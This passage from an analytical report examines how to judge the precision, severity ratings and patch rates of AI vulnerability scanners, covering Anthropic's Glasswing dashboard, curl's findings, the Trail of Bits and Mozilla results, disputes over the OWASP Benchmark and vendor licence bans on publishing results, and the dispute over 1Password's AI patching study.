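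Scans with a threat model cost about a fifth less than scans without one. That saving is minor if checking costs hundreds of times more than scanning, as it did in Contrast's example. The time saved by removing irrelevant findings probably matters more, but Apache gives no figure for it. It reports "low levels of false positives" without giving a rate, the number of findings or the hours its projects spent on them.

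Anthropic donated the computing for Apache's scans, but the committees still had to write the threat models and assess the findings. Apache's reports list the most urgent problems first, based on how people use the software, so volunteers with little time can start with those.

### Do reproducers, patches and filters reduce the work?

A reproducer is an input or short program that triggers the reported flaw. Stenberg lists the ability to build reproducers among the improvements in recent AI tools. Running one quickly shows whether the bug exists, but it may not show whether the bug is a vulnerability. A test program that calls `save_name` directly with 200 bytes will crash even if no attacker could get the real program to make that call.

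Suggested patches can save time too. Apache's findings came with patches that had already gone through a separate review. During the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, a maintainer of the networking library Netty said that the bottleneck was now fixing flaws rather than finding them. Stenberg says that reports to curl rarely include fixes, but that the fix is usually quick once the maintainers have confirmed the flaw. A patch would therefore save curl less time than a convincing explanation of how an attacker could reach the bug.

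A maintainer also has to check the patch, because a wrong one can pass the automatic tests, as many did in the AI Cyber Challenge study. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Tunc, 2026) examines what happened after GitHub introduced an AI code reviewer in 2025. Reviews of human contributions became faster, but contributions from bots took longer to review and merge, and maintainers' total workload rose. These were general code changes, not security patches, so the result is only a warning about what might happen if AI tools attach a patch to every finding.

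The best evidence that filtering works comes from Tencent. Du and colleagues asked language models which of the 433 warnings were false. With a basic prompt, the models removed 26% to 52% of the false alarms. A method called LLM4PFA removed 94% to 98% by combining a model with static analysis of whether the program could follow the reported path. It cost no more than 12 cents per warning, but it also discarded 12% to 25% of the real bugs, depending on the model.

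With Claude Opus 4, the filter would leave about 112 of the 433 warnings, including 92 of the 105 real bugs. Under Tencent's review system, this would cut the work from 127 hours to 22, saving about eight hours for each of the 13 real bugs lost. That looks worthwhile for minor errors, but not for a vulnerability that could expose customers' data. Du and colleagues suggest that the filter could replace a round of human review without compromising reliability, which is hard to reconcile with losing one real bug in eight.

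The filter may also do worse outside the study, which covered three types of bug and excluded warnings that reviewers couldn't settle, presumably the most time-consuming ones. Contrast tried filtering 523 findings from its AI scans without these restrictions. Claude confirmed 1.1% of them as real and left 73% for further analysis. A panel of three models from different developers confirmed 14.9% and left 57%. In both cases, engineers would still have had to look at more than 70% of the original list, and Contrast's engineers found that half of the findings remaining after the panel's review were false.

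## Who decides whether a reported finding counts as a vulnerability?

Two people can check the same finding carefully and still disagree about whether it counts as a vulnerability. A security firm may stop once it has reproduced a crash and located the faulty line, but the software's maintainers also have to decide whether an attacker could cause that crash. The missing check in `save_name` may be a bug, as the firm reports, without being a vulnerability in the maintainers' program. The precision of a list of findings therefore depends on who judges the findings and what criterion they use.

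### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic has a public dashboard for its open-source scanning programme. It gave these counts for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings | How a finding gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 37,966 | Claude produces a crash or a hypothesis |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | One of six outside security firms checks it |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | The firm judges it to be real |
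| Reported after review | 1,862 | The maintainers receive a report that a firm has checked |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | The maintainers receive a report without that check |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainers reply |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainers release a fix |

Stage counts like these are much more useful than a single total, but they are easy to misread because some findings reach maintainers without going through the firms' check. Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports, and 63% of those had skipped the check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Anthropic had passed on 1,862 of the 6,009 findings that the firms confirmed, or 31%. Comparing 5,087 with 6,009 would wrongly suggest 85%. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the others, and some will be duplicates.

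Anthropic defines "acknowledged" to mean that the maintainer has responded, so a report counts as acknowledged even if the maintainer rejected it. The dashboard doesn't give a separate total for rejections, which would be more informative than the number of replies.

Anthropic's ledger lists findings that the company has reported or plans to report, and more than half of the 5,276 findings in one of the totals had never gone through the firms' check. Poireault (2026), in the trade press article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, misreads that total by describing the findings as validated, real and unique.

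### What does the 94.2% measure?

The firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, or 94.2%. The sampling error is only about 0.6 percentage points either way. How a vulnerability is defined and which findings are chosen for review affect the rate far more.

The rate includes flaws that somebody had already reported and "won't fix" findings, where the bug is real but the maintainers are unlikely to repair it, perhaps because it is outside the project's threat model or in code that attackers can't normally reach. Anthropic counts these because it relies on the firms' verdicts and only learns the maintainers' opinion after sending a report. The 94.2% is therefore closer to the share of findings that are real bugs than to the share that an attacker could exploit.

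Anthropic also gives priority to findings that look critical or high in severity, so the 6,376 aren't a random sample of the candidates. The counts don't support multiplying 37,966 by 94.2% to get almost 36,000 real flaws. Precision across the whole list would be 16% if none of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates were real, and 99% if all of them were. As with Xint's scan of OpenSSL, precision is probably lower for the whole list than for the findings checked first, but we can't tell from the dashboard how much lower.

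Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, has a more careful projection. At the time, Claude had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 findings as high or critical. The firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of these and agreed with the rating for 1,094, or 62.4%. Applying that share to all 6,202 gives the update's estimate of nearly 3,900 severe vulnerabilities. The estimate applies the rate only to the group that the assessed findings came from, though it still assumes that the 28% they had assessed were typical of the rest.

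Reviewing a random sample of 400 unreviewed candidates would remove the need for that assumption and estimate their precision to within about five percentage points. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings by 26 August, so the total rose by 1,368 in just under ten weeks. At that pace, reviewing the sample would take about three weeks, while reviewing all the remaining candidates would take more than four years.

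The rise in the rate since August is also not fully explained. The firms had confirmed 4,576 findings by then, or 91.4% of those reviewed. By November the number confirmed had risen by 1,433, but the number reviewed had risen by only 1,368. At least 65 findings that counted as unconfirmed in August must therefore have become confirmed or dropped out of the count. Otherwise the rate couldn't have passed 93.2%, even if every newly reviewed finding was real. There may be a good reason, such as firms settling cases they had left open, but Anthropic doesn't give one in its notes on changes between updates.

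VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, finds it odd that the rate rose while the ledger filled up with duplicates and withdrawn findings. The definition explains much of this, since a duplicate can still count as valid. If the firms had confirmed all 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, leaving them out of the confirmed total would cut the rate to 62%. The real effect is probably much smaller, because many of the duplicates seem to have been in reports that skipped the firms' check. Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports by early October, according to Poireault, but the dashboard listed only 3,225 in November. Anthropic explains that it found many duplicates among the findings it had already reported to maintainers, and stopped counting them.

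### Why has so little been patched?

Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported findings, or 12%. Some of the other 88% may be false positives, but others may be waiting for someone to read them or write a fix. Anthropic calls the patch count a more reliable measure of impact than the firms' verdicts, but a lagging one.

Anthropic said in May that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. It was probably missing some patches, because it has to scan for any that maintainers release without an advisory.

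The share of findings patched can fall even while the number of patches grows. In one of Patrick Garrity's reviews of the programme for VulnCheck, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), the ledger counts for early September add up to 2,298 reported findings. The dashboard then listed 421 as patched, or about 18%. By November the number patched had risen by half, but the number reported had more than doubled, so the share fell to 12%. A fairer measure would count how many of the findings reported in one month the maintainers had patched, rejected or left unanswered 90 days later.

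Who owns the code also affects how many findings get patched. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software. By about the same time, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs reported to them. This difference reflects how much time and control each group had, and is little evidence of how accurate either set of findings was.

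VulnCheck's November review reports far fewer fixes, 217, with only 15 since September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked these figures against the dashboard and found that 217 is the number of ledger entries marked "fixed", while 629 is the number of findings with a patch. The ledger may not mark a finding as fixed until Anthropic publishes its details, usually some time after the patch. By the dashboard's count, maintainers patched another 208 findings between VulnCheck's two reviews.

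Cornelißen also runs a small AI scanning project that has reported 120 findings to 15 open-source projects, and 80% of those findings have been fixed. People check each finding and attach reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it. These checks probably help the fix rate, as does the low volume of reports, which averages eight per project.

### Forty-five findings in curl

The sharpest disagreement over what counts as a vulnerability comes from Stenberg's project, curl. In autumn 2026, curl joined a free Anthropic service for important open-source projects. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, enrolled projects receive the model's reports without a human reviewing them first.

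On 5 November curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 rated low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability (all low severity) | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last finding had the problem backwards. It recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

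Of the 45 findings, 5 were correct if only vulnerabilities count (11%, 95% interval 4.8% to 23.5%), and 41 were correct if any real bug counts (91%, 95% interval 79.3% to 96.5%). The intervals are based on treating the 45 findings as a sample of what the scanner would report on code like curl's, so they don't cover other kinds of project.

Both percentages are valid, but they measure different things. The 91% is good evidence that the model can read C code and notice real mistakes in it, while the 11% matters to someone deciding whether to issue a security advisory. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily.

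Curl's results call Anthropic's true-positive rate into question, as VulnCheck argues, but less than the gap between 94% and 11% suggests. Anthropic's rate includes real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, so the 91% is the closer comparison. The findings also differed in severity, because the firms review the most severe ones first, while the scanner had rated almost all the curl findings as low. Nobody knows how many of the 45 curl findings the firms would have confirmed.

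Curl was also a difficult test because the project had recently raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability and now classes more of the unlikely problems as ordinary bugs. About 43% of the vulnerability reports it received earlier in 2026 turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of this batch. Some of that increase must come from the stricter rule, so the same scanner output would have had higher precision a few months earlier.

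Verdicts on individual findings can also change. When VulnCheck published its review on 9 November, the maintainers had rejected 19 of the 34 findings then public, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and left nine undecided. The final count of confirmed vulnerabilities among all 45 findings was five, so the maintainers must have reversed at least one confirmation. Maintainers know their software best, but an evaluator who uses their verdicts as ground truth should record the date of the verdicts and the rules the maintainers were applying.

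Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports that someone with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos ran it on about 178,000 lines of curl's code in May. The scan's report listed five vulnerabilities that the model itself had labelled "confirmed". After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described limitations that curl's documentation already covered.

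One in five is 20% (interval 4% to 62%), so this result is compatible with the 11% rate in November and with a much higher one. The same report described about twenty other bugs that it didn't present as vulnerabilities, and almost none of them were false positives. The model was apparently good at finding bugs but less good at identifying which ones mattered for security.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, since it hadn't found more or deeper problems than earlier AI tools. But those tools had already led to 200 or 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, after years of fuzzing and static analysis, so the easier flaws were already gone when Mythos searched the code. Experts quoted by SecurityWeek disagreed about whether the result reflected the maturity of curl's code or the limits of the model. Rerunning the older AI tools on the same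 version of the code would have helped settle this. If they had found nothing new, a single extra vulnerability would have been evidence in Mythos's favour.

### Who sets the severity?

Assessors who agree that a vulnerability is real may still disagree about how much damage it could do. Anthropic's dashboard lets readers filter findings by three severity ratings, from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainers. In September Garrity compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' for findings that had both. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way.

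This is good evidence that Claude overrates the severity of the findings that Anthropic reports. Claude rated nine out of ten findings in Garrity's comparison as severe, but in May it gave a high or critical rating to only 27% of all its findings. The difference probably arises because Anthropic reports the most severe-looking findings first.

That order of work also makes overrating easier to detect than underrating. Even if Claude rated findings too high as often as too low, many of those at the top of its list would be overrated, and checking only those would make Claude look biased. To test for bias, the firms would also have to check findings that Claude rated medium or low, and publish how many of those ratings they raised.

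The maintainers' 51.3% also has a selection problem. A maintainer's rating usually comes from a published advisory, and maintainers may fix a minor flaw without publishing one. If they had rated every finding they received, they would probably have considered a smaller share severe. Garrity doesn't give the number of findings compared, so the size of the sampling error is unclear too.

The firms' ratings lie between the other two. Of the 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical by May, the firms judged 1,587 to be real. They kept the rating for 1,094 of those and downgraded the other 31%.

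No assessor here is neutral, since a developer benefits from a long list of severe flaws and maintainers may prefer not to announce one in their own software. It would help if each rating came with its reasons. These are usually given using CVSS, a standard scoring system that records such things as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network and whether they need an account first. Garrity points out that the ledger gives only the final rating, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude and the maintainers disagreed about the facts of a flaw or used different scales.

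### Totals that didn't add up

In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity first compared Anthropic's totals with its published records in June. The ledger contained 27 fixed findings, but Anthropic's announcement had mentioned 88 security advisories. The ledger also lacked the FreeBSD vulnerability that Anthropic had used as its main public example.

The September review found more mismatches. The dashboard listed 421 patched findings, but the ledger listed 202. Anthropic's two lists of CVE numbers had 70 and 82 entries, and its two lists of GitHub advisories had 49 and 77. In 18 cases, the flaw was real but the maintainers had patched it before Anthropic reported it.

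Some of these differences may have harmless causes. Anthropic updated the ledger in infrequent batches, and a finding can have both a CVE number and a GitHub advisory, or neither. But the totals came without an explanation of how they fitted together, so readers could only guess at the causes.

Anthropic has since corrected some of the problems. The FreeBSD vulnerability now appears in its list, and the notes to the November update explain why three totals fell. The ledger also includes a digital fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can check later that nobody has altered its details. Garrity could find the mismatches only because Anthropic had published this much detail, and critics cannot check the claims of a developer that publishes only one large total.

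VulnCheck's November review has errors too. It gives the number of duplicates as 1,654 in the text and 1,670 in a table, and only the smaller number fits the ledger's total of 7,349 entries. VulnCheck also blames the increase in duplicates on Anthropic's slow reporting, which it says gave other people time to find the same flaws. But in the ledger, Anthropic uses "duplicate" for two of its own findings that are the same bug, and counts an entry as withdrawn if somebody else already knew about the flaw. The duplicates are therefore evidence that Claude reports the same bug more than once and that Anthropic was slow to notice.

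VulnCheck offers a useful independent count of CVE numbers that credit Anthropic. It searched public advisories and Linux kernel changes as well as the ledger, and found 442, almost twice the 230 assigned to findings in the ledger. It then compares the 442 with the 217 "fixed" findings and concludes that it has tracked twice as many vulnerabilities as Anthropic has disclosed. That comparison doesn't work because CVE numbers and patched findings are different units.

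### Trail of Bits and Mozilla

Trail of Bits, the security firm whose system came second in the AI Cyber Challenge, has a public dashboard for its own AI-assisted work on open-source software. In late October 2026 it covered 70 codebases and listed 2,036 potential bugs:

| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported + confirmed | 1,357 |
| Fix open upstream | 213 |
| Merged upstream | 466 |

The dashboard can't be used to calculate precision. Its three rows add up to exactly 2,036, so each finding is in only one of them. The first row, with 1,357 findings, must therefore combine confirmed findings that have no fix yet with findings that nobody has confirmed. A reader could easily take all 1,357 as confirmed and calculate a precision of 67%. The total also includes reports closed during triage, which have no row of their own. Separating "reported", "confirmed" and "closed" would solve most of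 the problem.

Maintainers had merged fixes for 23% of the Trail of Bits findings, compared with the 12% patched in Anthropic's programme. Trail of Bits usually supplies a fix with its report, which may explain some of the difference. The two percentages also describe different kinds of finding, because Trail of Bits counts "potential bugs", including many with a severity of "info" or "undetermined". Some of its entries may be duplicates. For example, two entries for the network tool Scapy have almost the same title and concern the same kind of malformed message.

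Most of these disputes don't arise with Mozilla's Firefox results, because the people judging the findings also maintain the program. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's engineers had to understand each flaw well enough to repair it, so the fixes are much stronger evidence than 271 findings confirmed by a model.

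The total still doesn't give the precision of Mozilla's scans, because it leaves out the findings that the engineers rejected. The tenfold increase doesn't isolate the difference between the two models either, since the code, harness and budget may also have changed between searches.

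## What goes wrong when sellers design, run or restrict the tests?

Companies that sell security tools often help design the tests used to evaluate their products, and some forbid customers from publishing results. Both practices distorted the evidence on static analysis tools. The best-documented case is the OWASP Benchmark.

### The OWASP Benchmark

The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation that publishes free security guidance, released the Benchmark in April 2015. It consists of small Java test cases, each with either one real vulnerability or harmless code that looks like one. A published file lists the right answers. According to OWASP, the first version had 20,983 cases. Version 1.2, which came out as a beta in August 2015, has only 2,740, but they form a working web application, so the Benchmark can also evaluate tools that test running programs.

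Contrast Security's press release *US Department of Homeland Security-funded project documents weak performance of application security* (September 2015) reported scores of 92% for the company's own product, 33% for the best commercial static analysis tool and 17% for the best commercial dynamic scanner, which attacks a running program from outside. Contrast's product was an interactive tool, which monitors a program from inside while somebody uses it.

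The release named the government department that had helped pay for the test, but did not mention Contrast's ties to the test. Dave Wichers, who led the project, had co-founded the consultancy Aspect Security with Jeff Williams, who was Contrast's chief technology officer. Contrast had grown out of that consultancy. The release also left out the software version, the configuration and the steps for reproducing the results, all of which OWASP asks for.

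Veracode, which sold static analysis and also resold Contrast's product, objected to the comparison. An interactive tool can detect a flaw only in code that runs, and the Benchmark comes with a script that exercises every input form. Veracode suggested multiplying the interactive score by the share of code that testers reach in practice, for instance 65%. That would cut Contrast's score from 92% to about 60%. This is still nearly twice the best static score, so the script alone doesn't explain the gap.

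Veracode also complained that people were comparing scores from different versions of the test. Contrast's release describes more than 21,000 cases, which fits the early versions, but the test didn't fully support dynamic scanners until the 1.2 beta. So the scores in the release probably came from two different versions.

Jason Schmitt, who ran HP's Fortify division, had meanwhile been arguing with Williams in the trade publication Dark Reading about whether one kind of tool was enough. Fortify and two other toolmakers also disputed the Benchmark's classification of certain cases as safe. The Benchmark had classified them that way because an attacker would already have needed a similar flaw to plant the data used in those cases. OWASP removed the cases because it saw good arguments on both sides.

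In December, eleven weeks after the press release, OWASP's board moved the project back to "Incubator" status until it had several community supporters and was independent of any vendor. OWASP (2016) explains that the board applied the same conditions to all its projects and planned stricter rules on the use of its name. The board was "not comfortable" with how a company had used the Benchmark to promote a tool, but considered the test itself worth developing. That judgment of the test seems right, since a seller's involvement doesn't make the test cases wrong. But the board didn't address in its notice whether the 92% was correct.

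### What does a score of 33 mean?

The Benchmark's score is recall minus the false-positive rate, a measure known as Youden's index. A tool that flags 98% of the vulnerable cases and 5% of the safe ones gets 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93, which OWASP writes as 93. A tool that flags everything or nothing gets zero. In this respect the index is better than F1, which rewards flagging everything.

Contrast called these scores percentages of accuracy, which made its rivals look worse than they were. Random guessing is right about half the time on a balanced test but has an index of zero. An index of 33 on such a test means that (1 + 0.33)/2, or about 67%, of the tool's verdicts are right, and Contrast's 92 means that 96% are.

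The index also hides which kind of mistake a tool makes. The first two tools in this table are anonymous commercial products, whose results ShiftLeft, another seller of static analysis, reprints in a white paper. The third is hypothetical. The last column gives each tool's precision on a program in which one place in a thousand is vulnerable:

| Tool | Recall | False-positive rate | Index | Precision |
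|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAST-04 | 61% | 29% | 33 | 0.2% |
| SAST-06 | 85% | 52% | 33 | 0.2% |
| Hypothetical | 35% | 2% | 33 | 1.7% |

(The index for SAST-04 differs by a point from the rounded rates.)

SAST-06 finds many more vulnerabilities than SAST-04, but it also flags over half of the safe code. The hypothetical tool misses most vulnerabilities, but its reports are about eight times as likely to be right. Veracode wanted OWASP to publish the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately so that buyers could decide how many false alarms they would tolerate.

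The overall score is also an average over 11 types of weakness, each of which counts equally however many cases it has. One false alarm on the 20 safe cases for XPath injection, an attack on queries to XML documents, therefore lowers a tool's score almost 12 times as much as one on the 232 safe cases for SQL injection, an attack on database queries.

### Fitting the tool to the test, or the test to the tool

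When the answers are public, a toolmaker can study each mistake and add a rule to prevent it. ShiftLeft's tool flagged all 1,415 vulnerable cases in version 1.2 of the Benchmark and 290 of the 1,325 safe ones, for a score of 75. The company traced all 290 false alarms to three recurring snippets of code. One snippet stores an attacker's text and a harmless text in the same table, then reads back only the harmless one. ShiftLeft's tool treated everything in the table as dangerous.

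Handling those three snippets correctly would have raised the score from 75 to 100. ShiftLeft says it could have handled them, but that doing so would have been "intellectually dishonest" because the extra analysis was too slow to use in its product. A less scrupulous rival could have gained the 25 points without finding any more flaws in customers' code. However, ShiftLeft's white paper compares its score on version 1.2 with its commercial rivals' scores on version 1.1.

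A company can also change the test to suit its tool. SonarSource, the maker of SonarQube, used the Benchmark's 1,572 injection cases during development, according to its *Takeaways from building a SAST product* (SAST, or static application security testing, is another name for static analysis). Its first attempt had 27% recall and a 21% false-positive rate, for a score of 6. Further work raised recall to 74% and the false-positive rate to 30%, for a score of 44. SonarSource then discarded 372 cases as unrealistic. On the remaining 1,200, it reports 85% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, for a score of 84.

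SonarSource's objections to those cases are reasonable. In many, code was labelled vulnerable only because it created an object that represents a file, without reading or writing anything. In others, a flaw was labelled harmless because it was in a branch that could never run, but SonarSource thinks programmers should fix such flaws anyway.

But SonarSource chose the exclusions after seeing where its tool went wrong. On the 753 safe injection cases, a false-positive rate of 30% means about 226 false alarms, and a rate of 1% means fewer than eight. The rise in the tool's score from 44 to 84 therefore reflects both the removal of cases it got wrong and any improvement in the tool. In 2023 a user scored a later version of SonarQube on the Benchmark and got 46, though strange results on some types of flaw suggest a problem with the scoring script.

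SonarSource decided that a score of 100 would be the wrong goal and began collecting vulnerabilities that open-source developers had fixed. A model that does well on an AI coding benchmark may need the same kind of check. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes it examined, all of which had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. The agents that wrote the changes dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

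### Licences that forbid publication

OWASP's team had results for commercial tools but didn't publish them under the products' names. It released an average for six static tools, along with anonymous scorecards, and warned users that publishing a tool's score might break the tool's licence.

Such terms are known as DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, who helped compare seven database systems in a 1983 paper. Oracle, whose product was among the seven, responded by changing its licence. *The Cybersecurity Threat Lurking in End-User License Agreements*, Miller and Heymann's statement to NIST from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, quotes three such clauses from the licences of commercial static analysis tools. One bans any comparison, and another bars customers from disclosing any output without the seller's written approval.

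Coverity's licence for version 2009.2 forbids customers to disclose to third parties "any comparison of the results of operation of Coverity's software products with other products". A separate clause bars them from showing the tool's results to anyone except authorised users, so publishing them without a comparison would also break the licence. Both restrictions continue after the licence ends. The licence allows customers to analyse only their own software, as named in the order, so even running the tool on a public test set might have required separate permission.

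Miller had already published one of these comparisons. In his 2009 study with Kupsch, two tools missed the vulnerabilities that required a deep understanding of the code. He and Kupsch named the tools as Fortify's and Coverity's because the licences at the time allowed it. Both sellers' later licences prohibit publications of that kind. Years afterwards, lawyers for one of the companies demanded that the university withdraw the paper. The university's lawyers fought the demand and won.

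Sellers have a legitimate complaint about outside tests, because testers may configure a tool badly or use an old version. SonarQube's official Benchmark score of 33 was still based on a 2016 release three years later. But sellers can answer a bad test by publishing a correction, so they don't need a ban.

A ban makes the public evidence misleading even if every published figure is true. Contrast's score of 92 and ShiftLeft's 75 appeared under the products' names because the companies wanted people to see them. The six commercial tools that scored from 17 to 33 stayed anonymous. ShiftLeft lists seven products that may be among the six, so a buyer can't match any of them to its score. If companies publish only good results, the published scores will overstate how well the average tool performs, and buyers can't correct for this without knowing how many results stayed private.

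### Letters instead of names

NIST accepted a similar limit in SATE. It presented the exercises as research to improve the tools, not as a competition to find the best one, and it identified the tools only by letters in the fifth and sixth rounds.

NIST had good reasons not to rank the tools. Toolmakers took part voluntarily, so those that expected a low ranking might have stayed away. A ranking could also have misled buyers, because the order of the tools changed with the type of flaw and the rule for matching warnings to bugs.

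Buyers still lost a lot. They could learn that some tools found several times as many bugs as others, but not which product to buy. They couldn't check an advertisement against NIST's results, or follow one product across rounds to see whether it had improved. The companies presumably recognised their own results, so they learned more from a publicly funded exercise than the public did. Naming only the companies that agreed to it wouldn't have solved the problem, because those with good results would have been the most likely to agree.

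### Rules for antivirus tests

Testers of antivirus software do publish results that name the products, and they have argued with sellers about fairness for decades. In 2008 testers and sellers founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) to agree on rules. Under its principles, tests should be unbiased, statistically valid and reasonably open about their methods, and testers should verify that their samples are malicious. AMTSO also adopted a protocol in 2018 under which testers announce the test plan in advance and let the sellers of the tested products comment.

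This lets sellers point out a bad configuration or a mislabelled sample without giving them a veto over publication. It would have helped with several of the complaints about the OWASP Benchmark.

The rules did less to control sellers' behaviour. In 2015 three testing organisations found that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had submitted versions of its product that relied on another company's detection engine, while most of its customers had versions with that engine switched off. The testers withdrew the product's awards for that year. AMTSO's principles had not stopped Qihoo from cheating, and the testers exposed it through their own investigation.

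In 2018 the testing company NSS Labs sued AMTSO and several sellers, alleging that they had conspired against testers who didn't follow the protocol. The case ended without a ruling on the merits. Sellers who help write the rules for their own tests will attract this suspicion, whether or not it is justified. AMTSO probably made antivirus tests fairer to the products, but there is less evidence that it made the results more useful to buyers.

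### Why sellers should still run tests

A seller usually knows how to get the best performance from its product, which an outsider may take months to learn. Because toolmakers ran their own products in SATE, nobody could blame a low score on NIST's configuration. Sellers also notice mistakes in tests. SonarSource, for example, pointed out 126 Benchmark cases that no attacker could exploit. Wichers had proposed dropping them.

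Another advantage of seller-run tests is that they can provide results sooner. An AI developer can test a model before release, when most outsiders have no access to it, and publish the results in a system card on launch day. Early users would have no evidence if they had to wait for independent tests.

A seller's test is more credible if others can repeat it. Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025) cites an earlier Google report in which AI repaired 15% of a set of flaws found by fuzzing. Google's dataset was proprietary, so outsiders couldn't check the figure or run another model on the same flaws. Meta made its own benchmark for such repairs public, so competitors can look for faults in it.

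### Who gets to test an AI model?

Outsiders regularly publish unfavourable results about named AI models, as in the tests by AWS and by Cichoń and Dmitruk described earlier. So publication bans haven't hidden these models' performance as much as DeWitt clauses hid that of static analysis tools. But AI developers control who can use their most capable versions. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it gave access only to selected companies, according to Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "patching"*.

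A company that wants to keep such access has a reason not to publish harsh results, so a lack of criticism from these companies is weak evidence that a model works well. Some have reported problems anyway. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) says that the security company XBOW found that Mythos was less powerful at validating exploits and sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings. Palo Alto Networks saw a false-positive rate of about 30%, which fell as the company adapted the model to the environment. That figure covers products that used several models, so it doesn't measure Mythos alone.

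Competitors also publish comparisons. The security company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. This is useful evidence that a small model can recognise the flaws Anthropic reported, but, as with CyberGym, it isn't evidence that the model could have discovered them.

### The dispute over 1Password's patching test

In August 2026 1Password, which sells password-management software, launched a security research unit with a study of whether AI models can repair vulnerabilities, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet selected six recent vulnerabilities with complicated fixes and had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,480 patches under various prompts and working conditions. They then excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked for the official fix.

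1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the other 6,080:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed, with no unwanted changes | 26.0% |
| Fixed, but with unwanted changes to the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Not fixed, new vulnerability added, or both | 53.9% |

The study is smaller than it looks because all 6,080 patches are for the same six vulnerabilities. The success rate varied considerably between those six, so the 26% could be very different for another set.

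The paper explained that it covered only difficult vulnerabilities, but the publicity was less precise. 1Password's web page for its research unit, *Off-by-1 Labs*, applies the 54% figure to "AI-generated patches" in general. The paper's later title specifies complex, novel vulnerabilities. But 山下 (2026) still reported on 2 December, in the headline *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*, that three out of four AI patches were defective.

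Trail of Bits said that the benchmark misrepresents AI patching. It objected that some prompts specified the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that the models used their default reasoning settings rather than the highest (summarised in Wheeler, 2026, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*). It also calculated that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the attack supplied with the vulnerability, but acknowledged that this figure is far too generous because a patch can stop one attack and leave the flaw open to others.

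1Password had deliberately included wrong guidance to imitate developers who misunderstand a flaw. According to its revised post, 31% of the patches were clean fixes when the guidance was correct and 15% when it was wrong. On those figures, removing the wrong guidance would raise the overall rate by only five percentage points. However, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes the original paper's figure for correct guidance as 65%. The figures for wrong guidance agree, so the two sources may be counting different prompts or different kinds of success. 1Password has since conceded that its constraints may have limited what the models could do.

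The grading was a more serious weakness. The two models under test graded the patches, and their grades matched human reviewers' only 65.9% of the time, according to the paper as quoted by flyingpenguin. For one Linux flaw, the official fix used as the answer key contained a bug, which the maintainers corrected one commit later. The models reproduced this bug in 248 patches but, as graders, noticed it in only 24. The study reported that 4.5% of all patches introduced a new vulnerability. Adding the 224 missed cases would raise this to about 8%, so in this case the faulty grading made the models look better.

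Several of the people involved had ties to each other or to the companies. Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, which uses AI to find and fix bugs in open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes in the first week. 1Password's paper criticised two patches from that project. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, says that Trail of Bits was the previous employer of all the paper's authors, and that Hussain used to work there too. Hussain's main complaint is that the paper claimed there was very little earlier research and left out obvious examples, including AutoPatchBench.

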